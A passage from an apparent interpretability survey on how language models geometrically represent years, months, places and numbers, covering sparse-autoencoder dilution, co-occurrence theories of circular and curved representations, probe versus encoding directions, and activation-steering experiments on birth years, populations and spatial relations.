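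They then trained five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found dilution, meaning that rebuilding a curve well took many more features than the curve has dimensions. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of this work, gives temperature as an example. A feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the curve, and a feature for extreme heat is active at the other.

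The boundaries between pieces also depended on the type of autoencoder. For weekdays, some types divided the space by angle and others with straight cuts. Autoencoders trained twice on the same activations often learn different features, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest this may be because many divisions of a curve describe it equally well.

If a curve is spread over many features, a researcher has to group those features to recover it. Engels and colleagues grouped features whose dictionary vectors point in similar directions, but the vectors for distant parts of a curve may point in different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead grouped features by which ones are active together and which exclude each other. In a small comparison on colours, weekdays and temperature, this recovered the groups better than similarity of direction did. With the same method, they also found a curve they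 hadn't been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

### Pieces in the activations themselves

For most of the quantities Bhalla and colleagues studied, the raw activations formed smooth shapes in their leading principal components, and the pieces appeared only in the autoencoder's reconstruction. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) also describes historical years as a smooth one-dimensional manifold. This suggests, though not conclusively, that many reported pieces come from the method used to find them. Small kinks in the activations may not show up in a few leading components.

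If the network itself represents years in pieces, they should be visible in its activations without a dictionary or rotation. With tent-shaped detectors centred on the decades, the path through the average activations for each year would turn only at those centres, so it would change direction sharply at 1960 and 1970 and hardly at all in between. With a smooth curve, the turning would be spread over all the years. With a hard label for each decade, there would be gaps between decades, so 1959 would be much further from 1960 than from 1958.

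Some activations have such gaps. The clearest case so far is the season clusters that Tiblias and colleagues found in birth dates, but those clusters depended on the question and did not appear when it was about order.

Models may really represent written years in pieces because of how the years are tokenized. Most of the autoencoders that Bhalla and colleagues trained had some features that tracked the decade and others that tracked the last digit, so they were active every ten years. Llama 3.1 8B splits numerals into tokens of up to three digits, so it receives 1965 as 196 and 5. The decade and the last digit are therefore already separate in the input. Tokenization can't explain decade features for a song title, which contains no date.

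## Where these shapes come from: the statistics of text

The text around a song title or a town's name offers clues to the date or location that the name itself doesn't state. Writers tend to mention Memphis with Nashville more often than with Seattle, and 1964 with 1965 more often than with 1864. Learning these regularities helps a network predict words, and they may be enough to produce many of the maps, circles and curves that researchers find in activations.

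### Maps from newspaper text

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested this idea on 50 large American cities. They sampled three to five million words from each of three mid-1990s newspapers and applied latent semantic analysis. This method counts how often each word occurs in each paragraph and compresses the counts into a vector of 300 numbers per word. Two cities get similar vectors if they appear among similar words, even if no paragraph mentions both. They then used multidimensional scaling to place the cities on a plane so that those with similar vectors were close together.

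The table gives the correlations between positions on that plane and the true coordinates. The last column compares each city's population with how often the newspaper named it. For comparison, 28 students in Memphis marked the cities on a blank sheet and guessed their populations.

| Source | Longitude | Latitude | Both together | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
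| New York Times | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| Los Angeles Times | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Short phrases from the web | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 | Not given |
| Students | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

These maps are crude. The best correlation for longitude explains only 37 per cent of the variance, and the one from the New York Times text explains 8 per cent. But the method started with no geographical information, and the articles weren't about geography.

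Newspapers often print the state after a city's name, so Memphis and Nashville might look similar only because both appear next to "Tennessee". To check this, Louwerse and Zwaan counted how often two cities occurred in the same four- or five-word phrase in a trillion-word collection of web text. The correlations were about as high, but required a vastly larger collection.

The number of mentions predicts population better than the students' guesses did, but it also reflects what makes the news. The Los Angeles Times sample contained "Washington" 2,404 times and "Los Angeles" 948 times.

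*Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) points out that the statistics used to make such a map can't distinguish it from its mirror image, so the researcher has to supply the orientation. It still concludes that a geographical map doesn't strictly require any spatial computation. The method even works for a fictional place, since *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) reports that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle Earth.

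### Fixed word vectors under the same probes

Barenholtz ran this kind of comparison with GloVe and fastText on the places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark had used. Both methods, like Word2Vec, give each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and fitted the usual ridge probes. The R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

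The next table covers only the entries with their own Wikipedia article vector, so that every method faces the same test.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, words averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia words averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
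| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The scores for averaged words are less impressive than they look, because Garg's regression on the letters of the names alone reached about 0.6 for both places and historical figures. A probe on averaged word vectors may partly rely on the same cues, such as a typically Polish surname. The article vectors are better evidence that word associations contain geographic information, because they score much higher than the spelling regression.

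Some of the associations are easy to recognise. In GloVe's vector space, the names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", those of western places are closer to "ucla" and "purdue", and those of southern places are closer to "dengue". A probe can estimate a place's coordinates by adding up many such hints, though none of them gives a coordinate directly.

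Barenholtz also tested how much of Llama 2 7B's readout overlaps with the fixed vectors, by predicting each name's activation from its fixed vector and subtracting the prediction. This removed a third or less of the variance in the activations, but R² fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39 for coordinates, and from 0.78 to about 0.3 for year of death. Removing the same amount of variance along random directions left R² almost unchanged. Most of the information the probe uses is therefore also in the fixed vectors, though much of it may be only the country or the century.

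### From counts to waves

None of this explains why months should form a circle and years a bent curve. Karkada and colleagues derive both shapes from one assumption about word counts. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and P_i the overall frequency of word i. They measure how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / ½(P_ij + P_iP_j) ≈ log(P_ij / P_iP_j).

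Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that methods like Word2Vec in effect choose word vectors whose dot products match M as closely as possible. The best such vectors are built from the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that is only rescaled when multiplied by M, and the scaling factor λ is its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector, multiplied by √λ, gives one component of the word vectors, so the components with the largest eigenvalues vary most across words.

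Karkada and colleagues assume that M_ij depends only on the interval between two values, so January and March have the same score as June and August. They call this translation symmetry, because moving both words by the same amount does not change the score.

To see why waves result, number the months j from 0 to 11 and write C(d) for the score of two months d apart. Multiply M by a wave that completes k cycles in a year, cos(θj) with θ = 2πk/12. The result for month j is

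Σ C(d) cos(θ(j + d)) = cos(θj) Σ C(d) cos(θd) − sin(θj) Σ C(d) sin(θd),

where d runs over the twelve possible separations. The last sum is zero because C(d) is the same forwards and backwards. What remains is the original wave multiplied by a constant,

λ_k = Σ C(d) cos(2πkd/12),

so the wave is an eigenvector. The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue. Slow waves usually have the largest eigenvalues, because neighbouring months have high scores and nearly the same position on a slow wave. On a fast wave, the contributions mostly cancel.

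### Twelve months

Suppose the score for a pair of months is 1 for a month with itself and halves with every month of separation. Adding the contributions from both directions around the year, and from further laps, gives about 0.50 for neighbours, 0.25 for months two apart and 0.03 for January and July. The eigenvectors of the resulting matrix are waves around the year. The wave with zero cycles has the same value for every month, so subtracting the average removes it.

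| Cycles per year | Components | λ | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.95 | 43% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 22% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 13% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.43 | 10% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.35 | 8% |
| 6 | 1 | 0.33 | 4% |

The first two components are a cosine and a sine of equal size, so plotting them together places the twelve months evenly around a circle. The third rises and falls twice over the year, which bends the circle into the shape of a saddle's edge. This would explain why the circles that Modell and colleagues examined in Mistral 7B weave up and down in a third dimension.

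Plotting only the first two components gives a flat circle, but the vectors have a much more complex shape. Across all eleven components, January is 1.00 from February and 1.39 from July. On a flat circle, July would be nearly four times as far away as February.

### Years and other open ranges

Years don't wrap around, so the first and last years in a range have neighbours on only one side, and the sum over separations gets cut off. Karkada and colleagues solve this case for a score that falls exponentially. They put the years at positions x from −1 to 1 and set C = exp(−|x − y|/σ), where σ controls how quickly the score falls. In the limit of very closely spaced values, an eigenvector becomes a function f(x) that satisfies

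f″(x) = −k²f(x), with λ = 2σ/(1 + σ²k²),

apart from a constant that keeps its average at zero. The solutions are again sines and cosines, but conditions at the ends of the range determine their frequencies. For the sines, the condition is tan k = −σk, so the waves don't fit the range a whole number of times.

If σ = 1 and the years run from 1900 to 2020, the score falls to 37 per cent over sixty years. The first component is proportional to sin(2.03x), and the second to cos(3.29x) minus its average. The first mostly rises from the earliest year to the latest, while the second is high in the middle and low at both ends. Together they trace an arch, and higher components add ripples to it.

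The year is still easy to read. In this example, the first component alone predicts it with an R² of 0.95. The second adds nothing because it has the same value at equal distances on either side of the middle, but the third raises R² to 0.99.

A position on a loop is harder to read. As on the full circle discussed earlier, the first pair of waves gives an R² of only 0.61, and reaching 0.94 takes ten pairs. Karkada and colleagues prove a limit on the probe's error for loops and their equivalents in two dimensions, assuming that slower waves have larger eigenvalues. They find that the error shrinks as the probe uses more components. They test the predicted rate on years, which form an open range that their theorem doesn't cover.

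### Tests on real text and edited counts

Karkada and colleagues tested the assumption by counting words in 2.72 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The scores for pairs of months and pairs of years depended mainly on the interval between them and fell roughly exponentially as it grew. Word vectors computed from these counts had the predicted shapes. The training error of a linear probe for years from 1900 to 2020 fell at about the predicted rate as the researchers added components.

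The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia discusses far more than the years around them. The vector for "May" was out of place because the word is also a verb, so the researchers left it out when they computed the components.

They found similar shapes in Gemma 2 2B, a language model from 2024. Given the prompt "The month of the year is May", the model largely corrected May's position over successive layers, which no fixed word vector can do. Years with the same final digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, also had similar activations. The theory doesn't predict this similarity, which arises because the model receives each digit as a separate token.

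For the 48 mainland states, the researchers assumed that scores depend only on the distance between states on the map. Under this assumption, the leading components should vary slowly across the country, and the researchers found roughly this pattern in word vectors, a text embedding model and Gemma. This comparison is looser than the others because they chose the strength and range of the assumed scores by eye and dropped Gemma's first component, which reflected whether a state's name had two tokens.

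The theory also holds only approximately for real counts. It assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but in the Wikipedia data about half are negative. Karkada and colleagues show that a weaker assumption is enough to produce the same shapes, but the predicted overall size of the components is usually wrong.

The experiment on altered data tested whether the circle depends on months appearing together. The researchers set the score of every pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance. In word vectors with 1,000 dimensions, the months still lay around a circle in the right order. The researchers edited the table of counts and left everything else in sentences with two months in place, although the abstract describes the experiment as removing all such sentences.

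The circle remains when the month pairs are erased because the use of other words also varies with the season. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Erasing the month pairs changes only 144 entries in the table, and thousands of others still vary with the season. With as many dimensions as there are words, the vectors could reproduce the erased scores exactly, and the circle would vanish. With fewer dimensions, they must fit the patterns that many words share.

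This is strong evidence that word counts are enough to produce these shapes, but weaker evidence that they are the cause in language models, because nobody in these studies trained a language model on altered text. The theory also covers only words that stand for values, not quantities that a model calculates. Karkada and colleagues list the character-counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku among the shapes they explain, but that model adds up token lengths as it reads, and the text contains no word for "42 characters so far". A similar curve could arise there if the best representations of two counts depend only on the difference between them, but word co-occurrence would not be the cause.

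### Why a scale might be logarithmic

If scores depend only on the interval, the resulting vectors are spaced the same way across the whole range, so the theory can't explain why recent years are further apart in GPT-2 or why large numbers are closer together. Efficient coding, an idea from neuroscience, might explain both. It says that a system with limited resolution should devote most of it to the values that occur most often.

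*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) gives a derivation. Suppose a network stores the number s at position φ(s) on a line from 0 to 1, with the same amount of noise everywhere. The steeper φ is around s, the easier it is to distinguish s from its neighbours. If s occurs with frequency p(s), and training rewards resolution in that proportion, the best code maximises

∫ p(s) log φ′(s) ds, subject to ∫ φ′(s) ds = 1.

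The constraint means that extra resolution for some numbers must come at the expense of others. At the optimum, the gain from a little more slope, p(s)/φ′(s), is the same everywhere, since otherwise moving some slope to another number would help. So φ′(s) is proportional to p(s), and φ(s) is the share of all numbers in the text that are no larger than s. If frequency falls as 1/s,

φ(s) ∝ ∫₁ˢ (1/t) dt = log s.

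For numbers from 1 to 1,000, this puts 10 a third of the way along the line and 100 two thirds of the way.

The result depends on the training objective. Minimising the average squared error would, by the same method, make φ′ proportional to the cube root of p, and position would grow as s^(2/3), which is much less compressed than a logarithm. Minimising squared error relative to the size of the number gives a logarithm again. The derivation describes an ideal code. The same paper notes that it doesn't describe individual neurons, some of which respond most strongly to a middle range of values.

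Measured number frequencies only partly support this derivation. Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and found that the frequency of a number s falls as s^−0.773. The derivation then predicts that position grows as s^0.227 instead of log s. Each step from one power of ten to the next would be 1.69 times as long as the one before, compared with 1 for a logarithmic scale and 10 for an evenly spaced one. AlQuabeh and colleagues used PCA to measure these steps in models and found ratios between 0.54 and 1.33, so the models' scales were more compressed than the derivation predicts from these frequencies.

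Cacioli considers any exponent from 0.5 to 1.5 close enough for approximately logarithmic compression. That range is generous, because an exponent of 0.5 gives a square-root scale, on which the gap between successive powers of ten grows more than threefold at each step. The count therefore supports a compressed scale but not a logarithm in particular. A single exponent also doesn't capture the extra mentions of round numbers and recent years. OpenWebText may also differ from the tested models' training text.

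On the scale that Modell and colleagues fitted to GPT-2, consecutive years in the late 1990s are about six times as far apart as consecutive years around 1900. If resolution follows frequency, as efficient coding predicts, the late-1990s years should also appear about six times as often in the model's training text. Counting how often each year appears would test this.

### Whether a readable map is a world model

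Gurnee and Tegmark presented their probes as evidence that language models learn more than "superficial statistics". Fixed word vectors are a fair example of such statistics, and probes can recover much of the same information from them. A high probe score is therefore weak evidence that a model has a map or timeline that it reasons with. Barenholtz draws this conclusion but does not claim that language models lack world models.

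GPT-2 represents the weekdays and the months as circles, but it does no better than guessing when asked to count forward from a given day. This is easier to explain if the circles come from word counts than if the network builds them to calculate with.

Where a representation came from doesn't settle what the network does with it. Goodfire accepts that the circle of months comes from the statistics of text, but argues that networks still compute with such shapes. Its example is a small model trained to predict the next image of a car in a valley. The car's positions lay along a curve in the model's activations. Moving an activation along that curve moved the car in the predicted image, so the model was using a curve it had learned from its training data.

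Language models can use a shape even if word counts alone could have produced it. For example, changing the position on the weekday circle changes the answers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. A map learned from newspapers could likewise be accurate, since cities appear together in text partly because they are close together in the world, and a network could use that map to answer questions about distance.

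Probes on Llama 2 7B's activations locate places more precisely than probes on the fixed vectors. When Barenholtz held out whole periods of history, the Llama probes predicted year of death with an R² of 0.19, while probes on all the fixed vectors tested did worse than guessing the average. Richer word associations might account for both advantages.

Barenholtz suggests testing cases where the facts conflict with the usual associations, such as a place described as being somewhere its name doesn't suggest. If a story put a town called Marseille on the coast of Norway, a model with only stored associations would still place it in the south of France. A model that tracks location should place it farther north, and its answers about the climate or the nearest capital should change too.

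## Changing a quantity by moving along one direction

A researcher can also try to make the model place Marseille farther north by adding a vector to the activation on its name, instead of telling a story. Control is linear if adding multiples of one fixed vector can set the latitude to any chosen value. The weights of a latitude probe are usually the wrong vector for this, as the earlier example of a song's year and language showed.

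### Readout weights and encoding directions

The same example works for places. Let the activation have two components, x₁ = z + n and x₂ = n, where z is the latitude and n is something unrelated, such as how formal the text is. The weights (1, −1) again give z exactly.

Suppose Marseille, at a latitude of 43 degrees, appears in a text with a formality of 5, so the activation is (48, 5). Adding 10 × (1, −1) gives (58, −5), which is a latitude of 63 and a formality of −5. Adding half as much gives the intended latitude of 53, but formality still drops to 0. Adding (10, 0) instead gives (58, 5), which is a latitude of 53 with the formality unchanged.

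*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes this problem in brain research. In one example, x₁ corresponds to a channel that picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and x₂ to a channel that picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier weights both channels equally, so a surgeon who used large weights to locate the brain signal could cut the wrong tissue. In another example, only one of two channels differs between the two conditions, but the best classifier gives the other channel twice as much weight.

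They distinguish backward models, which compute a quantity from the data, from forward models, which describe how the quantity shows up in the data. A linear probe is a backward model, and its weights are readout weights. The change in the activation when the quantity rises by one unit is the encoding direction, which is (1, 0) for the latitude above. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* restates their formula for getting from one to the other. For a single quantity it is

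encoding direction = Σₓw / Var(w·x),

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the activations. If z and n are independent, Σₓw is (Var(z), 0) and dividing by Var(z) gives (1, 0), as it should.

If z and n are correlated, the formula can't separate them. Suppose n tends to rise by c when z rises by 1. The formula then gives (1 + c, c), and adding this vector raises z by 1 and n by c. An edit meant to change only latitude therefore also changes formality, by as much as formality typically changes with latitude in the data.

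For a yes-or-no property, regressing the activations on the label gives the average activation with the property minus the average without it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that earlier comparisons found this difference can steer better than a trained probe's weights, even where both detect the property equally well. But *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of steering a model towards correct answers, including probe weights and the difference in averages, and none consistently improved success on new questions. This is possibly because a signal that predicts a correct answer doesn't necessarily cause it, though the evaluations were also small.

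### From two words to a range of years

Park and colleagues prove theorems that connect measuring a concept with changing it, for concepts with two values, such as male and female. In their framework, the model gives each possible next word y a score λ·γ(y), where λ is the final activation and γ(y) is a vector for that word. The dot product of λ with one vector gives the log-odds of "queen" against "king", up to a positive factor that can differ between word pairs. Adding cλ̄, a multiple of a second vector, to λ makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" as c grows, without changing the relative probability of "king" and its French equivalent, "roi".

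The steering vector must have a positive dot product with its own concept's readout vector and a dot product of zero with the readout vector of every other concept that can vary independently. In the latitude example, the encoding direction (1, 0) meets both conditions because its dot product is 1 with the latitude weights (1, −1) and 0 with the formality weights (0, 1).

These theorems don't settle where an edit to a year will stop. In a hypothetical model that treats each year as a single word, adding cλ̄ raises a year's score by 0.1c for each year it falls after 1902. The scores start at 10 for 1902, 5 for 1915 and 7 for 1929.

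| c | Score of 1902 | Score of 1915 | Score of 1929 | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 1902 |
| 1 | 10 | 6.3 | 9.7 | 1902 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 6.6 | 10.2 | 1929 |
| 2 | 10 | 7.6 | 12.4 | 1929 |

The answer stays at 1902, then jumps to 1929, and 1915 is never the top answer at any dose. If c keeps growing, the answer eventually becomes the latest year in the vocabulary. The dose needed to change the answer also depends on the initial gap between the scores. If 1902 had led 1929 by 6 points instead of 3, the switch would have taken twice the dose. The answers come in the right order throughout, so order is easy to achieve, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer moves by the right number of years.

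### Birth years, populations and elevations

Heinzerling and Inui (2024) ran the main experiment on real quantities in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*. They studied Llama 2 7B and 13B, Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B, all now old models. For each of six properties (birth year, death year, population, elevation, longitude and latitude), they took 1,000 well-known entities from Wikidata and asked each model for the value. They then fitted PLS to predict the model's own answers from its activations 30 per cent of the way through the network.

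Two to six PLS components were enough to reach 95 per cent of the best R² in every model. Heinzerling and Inui conclude that the properties occupy subspaces of a few dimensions, far fewer than the 50 to 100 principal components they say Gurnee and Tegmark's approach requires.

That count is the number of components needed to read the quantity, and the encoding itself could be simpler. In the latitude example, the first PLS component is (1, 0), which gives z + n. PLS needs a second component to cancel n, even though latitude is encoded along a single direction. If z and n have equal variance, the first component has an R² of 0.5. The figures for birth years in Llama 2 13B look similar, because one component reached at least 50 but less than 60 per cent of the best score.

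They shifted the activations of 100 new entities per property along one PLS direction at a time, in 80 steps from the lowest to the highest value that PLS had found in the training data. They rescaled these two values to −1 and 1. They applied each shift at five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens around the end of the name, because later layers can partly undo an edit made at a single point. They measured success by the rank correlation between the size of the shift and the model's answer.

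Here are some of Llama 2 13B's answers for the philosopher Karl Popper, who was born in 1902, and the German town of Zittau.

| Shift | Popper, 1st component | Popper, 5th component | Zittau, 1st component |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 | 12,000 |
| −0.3 | 1883 | 1882 | 25,000 |
| −0.1 | 1887 | 1882 | 40,000 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 1902 | 1902 | 10 million |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1929 | 1.3 billion |
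| 0.4 | 1932 | 1957 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 | 7.5 billion |
| 0.8 | 1941 | 2012 | 7.5 billion |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 | 7.5 billion |

The fifth component gives the most orderly birth years, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The first component covaries most with birth year but controls it less well, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Along the first component, the answers also go badly out of order at the negative end. The model gives Popper's birth year as 1619 between −0.4 and −0.7, then as 1888 again at −0.8.

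Even in the orderly column, the answer changes unevenly with the size of the shift. A shift of 1.0 adds 110 years, while a shift of −1.0 subtracts only 22. The answer jumps from 1968 to 2012 between shifts of 0.7 and 0.8, but doesn't change between −0.1 and −0.6. The pattern resembles that of the invented scores above, though here the edit passes through many more layers before it reaches the answer.

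The model's answers for Zittau's population don't follow a logarithmic scale either, on which equal shifts would multiply the population by equal factors. The first step up multiplies it by 250 and the next by 130, while the whole range of downward shifts only divides it by about three. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that tokenization and very common numbers play a part, since 1.3 billion was once the population of China and 7.5 billion that of the world. The regression may also contribute, because PLS, as they describe it, predicts the population itself rather than its logarithm, so the few entities with huge populations have a disproportionate effect on the direction. If that direction mostly separates countries from towns, a shift along it could well give Zittau a population the size of China's.

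Averaged over the 100 entities, control turned out to have little to do with readability. The table covers four properties in Llama 2 13B.

| Property | Best readout R² | Components for 95% of it | Rank correlation, shift and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 4 | 0.84 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 6 | 0.55 |
| Population | 0.79 | 4 | 0.65 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 2 | 0.88 |

Of these quantities, elevation is by far the hardest to read and the easiest to change in order by moving along a direction. Longitude and population have much higher readout scores than elevation, although Heinzerling and Inui take their low steering scores as a sign that the model doesn't represent them as well. Longitude may steer poorly because it jumps from 180 to −180 degrees. Elevation may steer well because its direction just means "bigger number", which might be enough to raise the answers in order. The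 side effects give some reason to suspect this.

### Side effects on other properties

Heinzerling and Inui also shifted activations along the direction for one property and asked about another. In Llama 2 13B, shifts along the birth-year direction had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the model's answers about death years. The average over all pairs of different properties was 0.58, compared with 0.85 for the property they meant to change. In Llama 2 7B the two averages were 0.53 and 0.65, so the effect on the intended property was only slightly stronger than on the others.

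The average of 0.85 is hard to reconcile with the scores for longitude and population. If the reported spread of 0.07 is a standard deviation over nine properties (the original six and three more), no score could be more than about 0.2 below the average, but longitude's is 0.3 below. The contrast between the two models may therefore be less clear than it looks.

A correct edit should have some side effects. People born later mostly die later, so an edit that moves Popper's birth to 1957 in a model's answers should also move his death. In the earlier formula, c is close to 1 for birth and death years, and moving along a direction estimated from real people changes both. This correlation doesn't justify a birth-year edit that also raises the model's estimate of a town's elevation. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model uses a shared direction for small and large numbers of any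 kind, which it converts into years or metres depending on the question, while the larger model also has directions specific to each property. They treat this as a hypothesis still to be tested.

Rank correlation can also exaggerate a side effect. If moving a birth year by a century also raised every elevation by one metre, the correlation would be perfect even though the side effect was trivial. Comparing the intended change with the unintended ones would require measuring their sizes, for instance in standard deviations of each property.

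### What a monotonic representation would require

Heinzerling and Inui give a formal definition of what they claim to have found. They adapted it from *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) and from Park and colleagues. A property is linearly represented if, for entities i and j with different values, the difference between their activations is a positive multiple of a steering vector u:

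xᵢ − xⱼ = αᵢⱼu, with αᵢⱼ > 0.

It is monotonically represented if a larger value also means a larger multiple. Because the second definition requires the same u for all pairs, it puts every activation on a single straight line. The activations for two people born in different years could then differ only in birth year, which is plainly false of real activations. Park and colleagues avoid this by comparing only pairs that match in every other respect.

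One can repair the definition by applying it to φ(z), the contribution of the value alone. It then requires φ(z) = a + g(z)u, with g increasing, so the network must place different values along a straight line, with any spacing. Heinzerling and Inui's experiment doesn't test this. They edit activations along an artificial straight line and record the answers, but they don't check whether the activations for people born in 1902, 1929 and 1957 lie on that line or any other.

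A curved encoding could pass the same test. If the values lie on a semicircle at (cos θ, sin θ) and the later layers read only the sine, pushing along the second axis will make the answers rise in order, even though most of the points along the way don't correspond to any real value. The tent-shaped detectors for decades could also pass if the later layers weighted them as a probe does.

So the data support only a claim about the order of the model's answers, and that claim has exceptions, such as the answer that Popper was born in 1619. Heinzerling and Inui are more careful in their discussion of Zittau than in their definition, and write there that activation space, "while apparently monotonic, is not linear in this direction".

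### Flipping comparisons

Heinzerling and Inui left open whether the same directions matter when a model compares two people. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) studied this question in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, using Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They asked the models whether one person was born or died before another, and whether one place lies further north than another. With the best wording, Llama correctly answered about 75 per cent of the questions about people but only 56 per cent of those about latitude, where guessing would get 50 per cent.

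PLS with five components predicted the birth year, death year or latitude from the activation on the name with an R² above 0.8. They then left the first name alone and added a multiple of the first PLS component to the last token of the second name:

h ← h + αv/‖v‖.

For birth and death years, moving along the direction changed the yes-or-no answer clearly more often than moving along a random one. The difference was small for latitude, which El-Shangiti and colleagues link to the model's near-random answers. The effect disappeared after roughly the first half of the layers. In Mistral, it peaked around layer 11 and was gone by about layer 16. Modell's edits to release dates similarly stopped working after the middle layers.

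These results are evidence that the models use the direction for more than stating a date. But the score counts any changed answer, whichever way it changes. If the question is whether Einstein was born before Newton, making Newton's birth later should change some answers from no to yes and none from yes to no, whereas an edit that merely confuses the model will produce both changes. The random directions partly control for this confusion, but a direction with a lot of natural variation may disrupt the model more than a random one for reasons unrelated to dates. The evidence from Qwen is also weaker, because it got only 58 per cent of the birth comparisons right with its best wording and under 10 per cent with several others.

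A flipped answer also doesn't show how far the date moved. Newton was born in 1643 and Einstein in 1879, so an edit that moves Newton's birth 240 years later flips the answer, and so does one that moves it 500 years later. The same experiment could measure distance by finding the smallest α that flips each pair. On an evenly spaced scale, two people born 100 years apart should need twice the α of two born 50 years apart. El-Shangiti and colleagues say that their results depend heavily on α and that they haven't explored how.

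### Moving cities and objects

Chen and colleagues took a different route to editing location in GPT-Neo and DeBERTa. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they changed a city's activation step by step so that a probe's reading moved towards chosen coordinates:

h ← h − ∂L/∂h,

where L is the probe's error. For a linear probe with weights w and squared error, the derivative is 2(w·h − y)w. Each step therefore moves the activation along the probe's readout weights, which is the direction that the latitude example warns against. The procedure does control the distance, since it slows down as the reading nears the target, but the distance is the probe's and not necessarily the model's.

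In one experiment, researchers trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from the last layer's activations, and edited the activations of an earlier layer. Moving the probe's reading closer to the true coordinates made the classifier more accurate, moving it away made it less accurate, and adding random noise made no difference. When they gave Tokyo the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change the predicted country.

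Chen and colleagues also tested which word GPT-Neo predicted after a city's name and "is located in the country of". Eighty steps towards the true coordinates raised accuracy by 0.0018, or about one city in 550, while eighty steps away from them lowered it to nearly zero. The researchers suggest that the model was already close to the best it could do, so adding information helped little and removing it hurt a lot.

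The collapse may simply reflect the size of the edit. With squared error, each step away multiplies the error by 1 + 2‖w‖², so the edit grows exponentially with the number of steps. Pushing an activation that far would probably ruin the prediction whatever the direction represented. The small gain and the shift in the classifier's scores for Tokyo are better evidence that location matters, because the edits that produced them had a definite target. However, neither edit made GPT-Neo itself place a city in a country the researchers chose.

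*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports much larger effects for the relative positions of objects. The researchers found a three-dimensional subspace for relations such as "above" and "left", and added vectors within it just before the model answered. They then counted how often the answer changed to match the added vector, across 100 cases for each relation.

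| Relation | Success |
|---|---|
| Above | 100% |
| Below | 100% |
| Left | 100% |
| Right | 79% |
| In front | 62% |
| Behind | 5% |

If the model read each axis linearly, pushes in opposite directions should work about equally well. This holds for above and below but fails completely for in front and behind, so the overall success rate of 74 per cent averages very different cases. Pushes on Popper's birth year also had unequal effects in the two directions. In both experiments, the model may favour some answers before any push, which would make a push towards them look more effective than an equal push away. The object test also measures only which side something is on, so it can't show whether doubling the vector doubles the distance.

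### How far per unit, and at what cost

Linear control of a quantity would be calibrated if adding αv changed the answer by kα, with the same k for every entity and over a stated range. A researcher who knew k could then calculate in advance the α needed to change an answer to 1985. Along Popper's fifth component, k varies with the shift. It is 135 years per unit for a shift of 0.2, 110 for a shift of 1.0 and 22 for a shift of −1.0.

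Several recent studies measure doses more closely, though they steer behaviours rather than years or places. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) used a probe's weights to steer a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to acknowledge a user's work without offering feedback. The model did so in 65 per cent of 60 cases without steering, 82 per cent when the added vector was half as long as a typical activation, and 98 per cent when it was equally long. At one and a half times that length, the text became incoherent. Readout weights can evidently steer a behaviour quite well, but the most effective dose was close to the one that made the text incoherent.

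*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested steering strengths from 1 to 20 on a range of personality traits. For most of them, the trait became more pronounced at low to moderate strengths and then faded, while coherence kept falling as strength increased. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that its measurements rule out an effect proportional to steering strength. A single score for how steerable a model is therefore depends on the strengths used to calculate it.

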